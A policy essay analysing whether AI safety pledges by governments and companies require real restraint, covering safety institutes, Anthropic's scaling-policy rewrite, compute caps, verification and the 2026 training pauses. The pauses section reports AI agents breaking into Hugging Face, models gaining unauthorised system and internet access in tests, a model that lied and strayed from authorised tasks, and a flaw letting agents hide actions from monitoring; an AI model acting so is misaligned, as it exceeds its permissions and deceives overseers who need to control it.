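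Even some of the research on society continued. In 2025 the institute published a study of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, and agreed with Google DeepMind to study AI's effects on economic activity. Critics were more worried about its new partners. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected that the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory signalled a turn towards military and security uses of AI.

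The plan to give the institute a legal basis seems to have stalled. Ilott and Leung had called it a critical step towards the power and independence the institute needed. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

A year later Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the science department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that a member of the Lords sought reassurance that the institute would keep up its momentum. The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but no law protects its remit, so ministers can change it again as easily as Kyle did.

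The institute has outlasted two changes of prime minister, and most of its work has continued or grown. This is good evidence that successive governments wanted the testing, but weaker evidence that the Bletchley promise constrained them, since none is known to have wanted to stop. The tests also don't commit ministers to act on the results, and Ilott and Leung stressed that the tests are not safety certificates.

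### The American institute

Lutnick was more hostile to his institute's past. In remarks that CIO Dive quoted, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

But the new centre kept much of the old work. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which described it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

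Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute was continuing its core mission because it had support from both parties, industry and the public. Both could be right, because a government can keep the testing staff while losing interest in the tests' original purpose. If MacKenzie is right about the reason, domestic support kept the institute going, and the Bletchley promise may have made no difference.

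### The EU's postponement

The European Union could not change course so quickly, because its commitments were already law. Under the AI Act, most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect six days earlier, on 27 July. According to The National Law Review (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

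No company missed the original deadline, because the EU postponed it before it arrived. But the delay left a much clearer record than the American revocation, because the European Commission had to propose the change in public and persuade the European Parliament and member governments to agree, which took about eight months. The separate duties on developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

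### Changing a pledge before it falls due

A government that writes its own pledge can also rewrite it, and usually needs nobody's permission. Suppose ten governments set targets for 2030. By 2028, six are on course and four are not. Three of the four then loosen their targets to match their forecasts:

| How an analyst scores the record in 2030 | Result |
|---|---|
| Against the targets as they then stand | 9 of 10 pass (90%) |
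| Against the targets as first written | 6 of 10 pass (60%) |

If the three governments withdrew their targets instead, six of the remaining seven (86 per cent) would pass. The ten governments' behaviour is the same in every case.

An analyst can avoid this problem by keeping every version of a pledge and scoring compliance with the first. That can be unfair, since a target may turn out to be impossible, or new evidence may show that it was aimed at the wrong risk. Both are more likely in AI than in most fields because the technology changes quickly. So it matters why a pledge was revised, and how close the state was to having to give something up to keep the original version.

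### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed one. If safety work fell too far behind, the company would have to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models, according to the policy as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

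Anthropic (2026) says it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, where one company might be unable to provide the safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that found security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one, and American politics had turned against regulation.

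The company also considered defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. An easy standard would have given it a perfect record, much like that of a government that pledges only what it already expects to do. The company instead dropped the pledge, which also removed the risk of failing, but at least did so openly.

Williams and Freund also explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the old policy, the more burdensome a threshold was for the company, the more reason it had to avoid declaring that a model had crossed it. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided on 10 February 2026 that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt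 with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a more demanding one.

The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to escape the obligation. It had already voluntarily published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covered part of what the obligation required. Anthropic has also made smaller revisions. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed the range of company insiders the standard had to guard against.

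Anthropic says the policy did change some behaviour. To meet it, the company built filters that block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy keeps the filters, and Williams and Freund find that it lowers none of the existing safeguards.

Anthropic had pledged to pause, but Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely to do so. A footnote also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without similar protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he admits that people could easily have thought it was binding itself. In the LessWrong comments on his post, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said people had made career decisions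 because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. The complaints suggest that Anthropic lost some trust by dropping the pledge, but not enough to deter it from doing so.

Anthropic now publishes non-binding goals instead of firm commitments to stronger safeguards, and it grades its own progress. By 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0, it had met two of these goals, including one to launch ambitious research projects on security. A company that meets a goal in five weeks had probably planned the work already, so meeting it is weak evidence of restraint. Anthropic has since replaced the security research goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

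### Shallow promises, or promises that bound one government?

The American reversal has two plausible explanations. The Bletchley Declaration and the later declarations may never have required much, in which case Trump had little to break. Or they may have influenced the Biden administration, and that influence ended when it left office.

The second explanation has some support. After Bletchley, the US institute arranged to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and ran joint tests with Britain. But Biden had signed his executive order before the summit, so he evidently wanted much of this anyway. Unless his officials continued some of this work only because of a pledge, the record is equally consistent with pledges that merely described his policy.

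Washington's renewed interest in 2026 helps test both explanations. If concern about frontier AI had belonged to one administration, it should not have returned while Trump was in office. But Trump signed the September accord with six AI companies and agreed to set up an incident channel with China. American policy seems to have followed the government's own view of the risks, and the pledges seem to have followed the policy. Britain's record supports the same conclusion, because it refused to sign the Paris statement while its institute kept testing models.

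The earlier promises could still have made the new ones easier. In 2026 Washington already had a testing centre, and most of the companies it was dealing with had written safety frameworks. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs, and says such policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU that require them. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause, but it must still publish a framework where those laws apply.

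An analyst could check how much of this Washington now uses. If the accord's auditors work from the companies' existing frameworks, or the renamed centre does the testing for the dialogue with China, the pledges of 2023 and 2024 may have had a lasting effect even though Trump dropped the policy they were part of.

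## What would national AI development look like without a pledge?

To find out whether the promises of 2023 and 2024 had a lasting effect in Washington, an analyst has to estimate what American companies and officials would have done without them. This takes one baseline for development, such as how much computing power companies use to train models and how often they release new ones, and another for safety practice. Safety practice needs its own baseline because companies can test more carefully while speeding up development, and slowing down doesn't mean they test more.

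Comparing signatories with non-signatories is of little use for estimating what states would have done without a pledge, because few countries have frontier developers and the two that matter most, the United States and China, have endorsed several of the same declarations. Analysts have to rely mostly on trends, published plans and existing law.

### How fast is development already going?

The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks it along with chips, data centres and spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, supplies most of the figures in this table:

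| Indicator | Trend | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | Five times a year since 2020 | Largest known run: about 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023 | Still growing at 2.5 times a year |
| Data centres | About two years to build one that uses a gigawatt | Largest equals 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips and uses nearly a gigawatt |
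| Capital spending | Quadrupled since early 2023 | Close to $1 trillion a year |
| Release dates | No steady interval | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |

Capital spending is the easiest measure to forecast. Listed companies publish it, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that its growth at the largest cloud companies had matched an earlier Epoch projection. But it only loosely predicts the size of the next model, because the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to You (2026), *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

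Training compute is harder to measure because developers often keep it secret. When they disclose too little, Epoch AI checks whether a model scores as well on tests as models known to be large. A company that trained its model unusually efficiently could therefore appear to have used more compute than it did.

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch can only estimate that Google DeepMind probably had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

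These series cover companies or the whole world, not individual countries. This matters less for the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of global AI compute, so the world's largest training run is probably American. For almost any other country, the global trend would be much too high a baseline.

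### A cap on training runs

Suppose the United States pledges that no company will carry out a training run of more than 5 × 10²⁷ operations before September 2027. In September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate was about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's model Grok 4, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The cap therefore allows a tenfold increase in two years. Whether it requires anything depends on how fast training runs would have grown without it. In units of 10²⁷ operations, with a cap of 5:

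| Growth per year | Largest run in September 2027 | Depth or slack | When the trend reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 18 | 13 deep | December 2026 |
| 5 times | 12.5 | 7.5 deep | February 2027 |
| 4 times | 8 | 3 deep | May 2027 |
| 3 times | 4.5 | 0.5 slack | October 2027 |

If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest developer would have to use 60 per cent less compute than it otherwise would, or delay its biggest runs by up to seven months. If compute grew threefold a year, the developer could train the largest model it wanted and still be under the limit by as much compute as Grok 4's entire training run used. The pledge would constrain the developer only if growth exceeded about 3.2 times a year, the square root of ten.

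Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for past growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, and the cap binds at every rate in that range. But past growth may not continue.

The projection also depends on the starting date. Counting from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, adds two months of growth. At three times a year, that raises the projection from 4.5 to 5.4, enough for the cap to bind. An analyst could also start from July 2026, when Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Growth of five times a year from that date gives only 3.3 by September 2027, so the cap would not bind.

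The July 2026 starting point is probably too low, because a developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing its compute. Epoch had expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, its large model from early 2025. Still, a government that wanted its pledge to look demanding would have good reason to quote the forecast from 2025.

The same cap would also restrict some countries less than others. If a country's largest run in September 2025 was a tenth the size of Grok 4, fivefold growth would take it to only 1.25 by September 2027, so it could sign the pledge without giving anything up.

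The exact growth rate would matter less if the limit were much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training enough to halt dangerous advances in AI. A limit that low would keep training runs smaller than they would otherwise be, whether they were growing threefold or fivefold a year.

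Even a cap that binds would leave most of a company's research unrestricted. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, each spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, such as experiments. A capped company could use those experiments to find ways of building a better model within the limit.

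### What can look like restraint?

Training runs may stop growing so fast even without a pledge. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but it needs two to three years to build a very large data centre with its own power plant. If existing chip factories can't meet demand, building a new one takes four to five years. Investors also prefer to see some returns before they pay for the next stage.

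For a while, companies can avoid the slowdown by giving a larger share of their compute to their largest training runs. Suppose a company's total compute grows 2.5 times a year and its largest training run grows five times. The run's share of the total then doubles every year. If it starts at 15 per cent, it reaches 60 per cent after two years and would have to reach 120 per cent after three. Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch thought fivefold annual growth could last only another one or two years.

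Companies have also been training each model for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects training times to reach a practical limit around 2027. If a government signed the hypothetical pledge in late 2026, growth might slow while the pledge was in force, and the pledge would appear to have worked.

More efficient training can have the same effect. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. The company had found it could get more from post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. If OpenAI had pledged in early 2025 that its next flagship model would use no more compute than GPT-4.5, it would have kept the promise easily. Yet its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024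 to $9 billion in 2025.

Computing power can also move from developing models to running them for customers (inference). One proposal for slowing development, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so this minimum would have required a substantial shift that year. It might not require one in a later year, because customer demand has been growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

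The amount of compute used for research can grow even as customers take a rising share of the total. If a company uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for research one year and 120 of its 400 units the next, the research share falls from 50 to 30 per cent while research compute more than doubles.

Work that a company moves abroad or hides disappears from national figures. If an American company trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the run may not count under a pledge that covers only American territory. Chips can also go missing from the statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

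*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for inspectors, who must check that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is and that the state has no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. Whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance fairly soon, but a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until engineers improve them.

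### What would safety practice look like anyway?

Safety practice tends to change in jumps, when a company adopts a policy, a law takes effect or something goes wrong, so there is no steady growth rate to extrapolate. The best baseline is usually a dated record of what companies already do, what they have announced and what the law will soon require.

Anyone can count published safety frameworks, as METR did after the Seoul commitments, and several jurisdictions now require them. Pre-release tests are harder to compare. The largest developers report on their main models, and the British institute says how many models it has tested, but a count doesn't show how thorough the tests were.

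Outside access seems to be growing, though nobody publishes a regular measure of it. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

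Very little information about security spending is public. The best evidence comes from occasional disclosures, such as Anthropic's statement in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Institute budgets are easier to find because they are public money, but an analyst needs several years of figures to see a trend.

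*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers a way to score all of a country's AI policies together, including laws, strategies and voluntary guidance. That would give an analyst a record of what a government had promised on paper at a given date. As the paper points out, whether institutions can carry out those promises depends on their mandates and budgets. Much of the evidence on companies also comes from the companies themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China rely on developers' own reports, which it says are no substitute for outside checks.

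A pledge can get credit for changes that the law would have brought about anyway. Suppose a government pledges that all ten of the country's developers will publish their test results, and four already do. If a law already requires this from the following year, the number will rise to ten without the pledge. The pledge would matter only if it made companies act sooner or discouraged the government from postponing the law, as the EU did with its rules on high-risk systems.

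Customers can have a similar influence. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will want evidence that the agent stays within its instructions, so a developer has a commercial reason to test for that. Competition can make developers more careful or less. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators within days, but a company can also cut its testing short to release a model before a rival does.

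### The pauses of 2026

Incidents are probably the hardest influence to separate from a pledge, because they can change companies' behaviour and prompt governments to make promises at the same time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work several times, much of it involving reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

| Company | What prompted the decision | What it held back | For how long |
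|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flawed training tasks and messy code | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for one large run |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models gained access to real computer systems during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
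| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced by GPT-6.2 on 17 November |

OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because its monitoring and security had to stay ahead of the risks. Anthropic paused parts of its training about six months after it dropped its promise to pause. Both were acts of restraint, but no international pledge is known to have required either.

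A company's earlier promises may still have played a part. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, and that this required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built those safeguards. If the framework caused some of that delay, that portion belongs in the baseline for any later government pledge, because OpenAI had already adopted the framework.

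Suppose the US government now pledged that American developers would pause training for at least ten days after a serious escape from a test environment. Both of OpenAI's training pauses would have met that standard so, judging by those pauses, the pledge would only record what the company already does. A 90-day pledge would require a pause at least 76 days longer than either of them, although OpenAI held back one large run for longer than the general pause.

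However, this record covers only two companies' reactions in one year, and other developers might respond differently. Companies might also become less cautious if a few years passed without another incident. A government pledge that required no change in 2026 could then require substantial change.

Expected regulation may explain part of the companies' caution too. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and leaders at both companies have said they favour pacing the frontier. They may have wanted to show that they could be trusted, or that a slower pace was possible. This explains Anthropic's earlier work less well, because the company began moving engineers to security and overhauling its training environments in April, before the July incidents and the calls for pacing that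 followed.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for shelving the release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised tasks or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Those are safety problems, but they would also annoy paying customers. The replacement arrived two and a half to seven weeks later than the original would have, depending on the planned October date.

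None of these delays would stand out in the trend for training compute. If compute grows five times a year, it grows about 5 per cent in 11 days and about 6 per cent in two weeks. Epoch's uncertainty about the growth rate is many times larger. Analysts know about the pauses because the companies announced them. The figures would look much the same if a company paused quietly, or said it had paused but carried on.

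### Has anyone published a national baseline?

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of what a particular country's AI developers and officials would do without an international pledge, to use as a baseline for judging the pledge. Several projects cover parts of this work.

Epoch AI projects how many models will pass various compute thresholds by 2030, with cautious, middle and aggressive scenarios. These ranges would help judge the 5 × 10²⁷ cap, but the projections are global and depend on models that companies have announced. The AI Futures Project comes closer to a national forecast, using a model of AI progress to compare American development at full speed with development under its proposed limits. The results depend on assumptions by two of its forecasters about how quickly AI will automate AI research, and they don't cover what companies would do about safety.

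Government institutes could measure more than outsiders can, since they already work inside some of the companies. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that national institutes work together on the technical capacity to verify AI agreements, and that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Both proposals would mainly help check what countries do after they agree. To estimate what countries would have done without an agreement, the institutes would also need companies' plans for future training runs, which are among the companies' most closely guarded secrets.

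## How could an analyst tell restraint from relabelled plans?

An analyst who wants a baseline for a national AI pledge will have to build one. This is much easier before a government announces its pledge, because afterwards officials have a reason to describe every existing plan as a result of it.

### Before the announcement

The analyst should first record what the state and its companies already intend to do, using budgets, laws waiting to take effect, published safety policies, chip orders and power contracts. Governments may act early when they see an agreement coming, as Isaksen thinks they did before the Helsinki Protocol, and a record made the week before a summit would include those early steps in the baseline. The analyst can avoid this by making one record before the negotiations and another just before the announcement, and treating any change between them as a possible effect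 of the pledge.

The next step is to fix a range of baselines, preferably with forecasts from someone other than the pledging state, because a government can inflate its own baseline, as Türkiye may have done. Documents written for other purposes are harder to manipulate, because a company that exaggerates its plans to a bank may end up borrowing too much. Companies could also leave their plans for future training runs with an auditor, sealed until the pledge falls due. That would protect their secrets, though a company that knew about the scheme in advance could still pad its plans.

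Suppose a government pledges to spend $100 million on testing frontier models in 2028. Its budget plan from before the talks allows $95 million. One outside forecaster predicts a cut to $80 million, and another predicts growth to $105 million. The pledge is $5 million above the government's plan and $20 million above the first forecast, but $5 million below the second. The analyst should record the pledge's depth as uncertain, because an average would hide the possibility that it required no extra spending.

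An analyst would do best to decide whether a promise required restraint or relabelled existing plans before anyone knows if the government complied. An analyst who already knows the outcome may be tempted to assume that a missed target was ambitious and that an easily met one was not.

### After the due date

Suppose the government spent $110 million on testing, comfortably more than it promised. Suppose also that in 2027 AI agents broke into several public networks, and two similar countries without a pledge raised their testing budgets by a fifth. The same increase would have taken this government's budget from the planned $95 million to $114 million, more than it spent. Against that updated baseline, the pledge had no visible effect, even though it required $5 million more than the government planned to spend when it signed. Two countries are too few for a firm comparison, so the analyst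 can say only that the effect was probably small.

If the government revised its pledge, the analyst should also score compliance with the original version. A government that loosens a limit just before reaching it gives more reason for suspicion than one that does so years earlier.

### Borrowing the tests for carbon offsets

Carbon regulators check whether a project would have gone ahead without credits. An analyst can ask similar questions about an AI pledge.

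An analyst can check whether domestic law already requires the pledged action. A law with a start date counts as a requirement, but a national AI strategy doesn't, just as a country's general emissions target doesn't count as a legal requirement for an offset project. Because states write their own laws, a government may pass a law to carry out its pledge, and that law is an effect of the pledge. The baseline should therefore include only laws from before the talks.

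An analyst can ask whether the state or its companies would have done the same thing without the promise, for profit or security. To test for profit, a regulator can compare a wind farm's expected return with the return that investors want. There is no such figure for national security, and the papers that would show what officials wanted may stay secret for decades, as they did with the Seabed Treaty.

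An analyst could check whether states or companies that didn't sign commonly do what the signatories promised. If they do, signing probably made little difference, unless the non-signatories were copying the signatories.

An analyst can test for restraint by looking for something that someone cancelled, delayed or paid for to keep the promise. The analyst should be able to name the project, its original date and who bore the expense or other loss. If nobody can name anything, restraint is unproven, though officials may have dropped an idea so early that it left no trace.

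These tests work less well for AI than for offsets. Researchers could compare 1,346 Indian wind farms, but only two countries, the United States and China, dominate frontier AI. They watch each other closely, and if one slows down, the other may slow down too or try to overtake it, so an analyst can't cleanly use either as a comparison for the other. A regulator can misjudge some offset projects and still estimate the overall share of good ones, but an analyst judging a single pledge has no other cases to average out a mistake.

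Baselines go out of date quickly when growth is fast. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* cites a 50 per cent rise in electricity use by AI-focused data centres in 2025. At that rate, a baseline that repeated last year's level would be a third too low.

The analyst's standard of proof should depend on who relies on the answer. If China holds back a project because it believes the United States is doing the same, a false finding of restraint does harm, much as a false carbon credit does when the buyer emits more in reliance on it. A mistake about a pledge to share testing methods would matter less.

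### Evidence that separates the two explanations

A state may have kept a pledge because the pledge restrained it, or because it had pledged what it was going to do anyway. Some kinds of evidence are more likely if the first explanation is right, but each can mislead:

| Evidence | Why it suggests restraint | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending departed from the earlier budget | Money moved after the pledge | An accident or a change of government |
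| A developer or ministry stopped a project | Somebody gave something up | The project was failing anyway |
| Likely losers opposed the pledge | They expected it to cost them something | Some groups oppose almost any limit |
| Signatories asked for exemptions | They expected to reach the limit | They wanted to keep their options open |
| Signatories had near-misses or broke the limit | They wanted to do more than it allowed | Bad luck or poor administration |

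Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst sees a one-in-three chance that a pledge restrained anyone. A thorough search would find a cancelled project behind 40 per cent of pledges that restrain and 10 per cent of those that don't. If the search finds a cancelled project, the probability of restraint rises to two in three. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to one in four, because many effective pledges leave no cancelled project behind.

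Strong domestic opposition would raise the probability further, but the two signs may not be independent, because the company that lost the project is probably also the one that complained.

When several states or companies face the same limit, an analyst can compare how close each comes to it. If many reported training runs fell just below a compute cap and hardly any fell just above it, the cap would probably explain the clustering. But companies might also have understated the size of their runs, so inspectors would need to check.

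### Why verification answers a different question

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as a way to make one party more confident that another is following the agreed rules. To verify a limit on training runs, inspectors would first locate the AI chips and exclude facilities that couldn't support a large run. They would then check what the remaining chips were doing. In one method, a data centre records its chips' work, and inspectors re-run parts of that work to check the record. The centre also shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

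If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations takes about 3.5 billion chip-hours. The largest data centre, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could finish it in a little over three months. Two hundred centres with 5,000 chips each could finish it in about five months if they could work together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

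But inspectors could do all this without learning whether the limit restricted anyone. Suppose governments capped training runs at 10²⁹ operations, about 200 times the largest known run. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from its September 2025 level, no developer would reach the cap until around the end of 2028. Until then, inspectors could verify perfect compliance every year even though the cap restricted nobody.

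A deep, verified limit might also fail to make AI safer. Baker and colleagues point out that confirming a model used fewer than a given number of operations doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger. A developer with better training methods might build an equally dangerous model with less compute.

Verification can still lead to deeper pledges. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit themselves if they can't trust their rivals to do the same. Inspectors' records would also help analysts estimate the baseline for the next agreement. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately, though most other methods need years of research.

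### The Antalya pledge

Türkiye's environment minister, Murat Kurum, said in September that it was time for governments to "start setting the terms" for AI's energy use, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey launches AI initiative ahead of COP31 climate summit*. He expected companies to disclose their energy use and run on clean power.

The final text is much looser. It gives specific actions only as examples and sets no figures, baselines or deadlines for them. In the annex for governments, signatories "indicate our interest and priorities" among options such as "progressively" asking AI suppliers for environmental data. A government could arguably start on that option by writing to one supplier.

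World Resources Institute's *WRI STATEMENT* (2026) suggests what a deeper pledge would contain, including mandatory disclosure of energy and water use. Such a pledge would also make companies pay for their own electricity grid upgrades, whereas the Antalya text mentions only "appropriately allocating" these costs.

ITU (2026) describes the commitments as "measurable actions". Türkiye's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, announced 271 concrete commitments from 80 endorsers, according to Anadolu Agency's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). That averages more than three each, but an endorser can add to the total by promising what it already does.

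The pledge very probably requires little from most endorsers. As a rough judgement, there is a one in ten chance that it requires a substantial change from a typical endorser. The most promising exception is an option for governments to start publishing an inventory of their digital sector's energy use and emissions, with the aim of eventually including AI. If a government that had no money set aside for an inventory in October 2026 published one by the next summit, that would be good evidence that the pledge had a modest effect.

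### Outside testing in the Paris call

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published in full by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That last phrase comes close to limiting the pledge to what developers already do. A company that already allows outside tests can carry on as before, and one that doesn't could argue that its existing arrangements rule them out.

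The September call by world leaders was more demanding than the Paris text because it included a demand for mandatory testing before deployment, according to the Hindustan Times. The leaders of Canada, Finland and Norway backed both. The Paris text's weaker wording may reflect concessions to the companies, which signed it but not the September call.

Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to outside testing before they signed, so the promise was almost certainly shallow for them. Outside scrutiny was also spreading among companies that didn't sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that Google and Meta didn't sign, though both had accepted external auditors under the White House accord. Auditors may not test models, however, so this is only partly comparable to outside testing.

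The verdict is less certain for smaller companies such as Domyn and Synthesia, because it is harder to establish what outside testing they had already arranged. If one of them published its first independent evaluation and had not planned one before the pledge, the pledge would deserve some credit.

The governments that signed may matter more. Early lists named six, but the Dutch government's list has nine, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Signatories also commit to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. That could require a lot if the standards are demanding. For now, the call contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc notes, so a company could allow a test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking a shared limit.

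### The compute cap

The depth of the hypothetical American cap, 5 × 10²⁷ operations until September 2027, is easier to judge because the cap is a number. The cap is deep if run sizes are projected from September 2025 at past growth rates, but it leaves slack if they are projected from the largest run known in July 2026. That second starting point is probably too low.

The cap would probably restrict American developers (perhaps a two-in-three chance). This estimate rests on a judgement about which baseline to trust, and new information could change it within months. If the few companies capable of such runs showed an auditor their plans, the auditor could nearly settle the question. Without access to those plans, an analyst could watch for companies asking to exclude post-training or runs abroad from the cap.

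### Would scoring depth do harm?

A government that expects critics to call its pledge shallow may decide not to sign. This is a serious risk, since Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all threatened to stay out of the Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period when other countries removed the slack from these three countries' emissions targets.

Suppose forty countries each cut emissions by 4 units more than they would have without an agreement, for a total of 160. If public scoring raised the average among countries that stayed to 5 units, the total would rise as long as fewer than eight left. Departures would reduce the total less if the countries that left had pledged almost nothing, but the agreement would still lose their reports and their participation in later talks. Analysts can reduce the incentive to leave by publishing baselines and actual behaviour for every important country, whether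 or not it signs.

The other objection is that scoring pledges by depth rewards those who start out reckless. Suppose one developer already has outsiders test nine of its ten models and pledges to have all ten tested. Another has outsiders test one of its ten and pledges to raise that to six. The second pledge is five times as deep because it adds five models rather than one, but the first developer is still more careful. An analyst should therefore publish the level of safety alongside the depth of the pledge, and give separate credit for precautions that a developer or state took before anyone asked for a promise.

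Rewarding deep pledges would make the problem worse. If governments gave money or easier access to chips to whoever made the deepest pledge, a company could announce an enormous training run it meant to cancel, or put off a safety measure until the next summit. Factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 had a similar incentive to produce more of it. Analysts can make this harder by measuring depth against plans made before the talks, but the safest course is to use depth only to judge what a pledge changed, and to base any rewards on how safely a state or company behaves.
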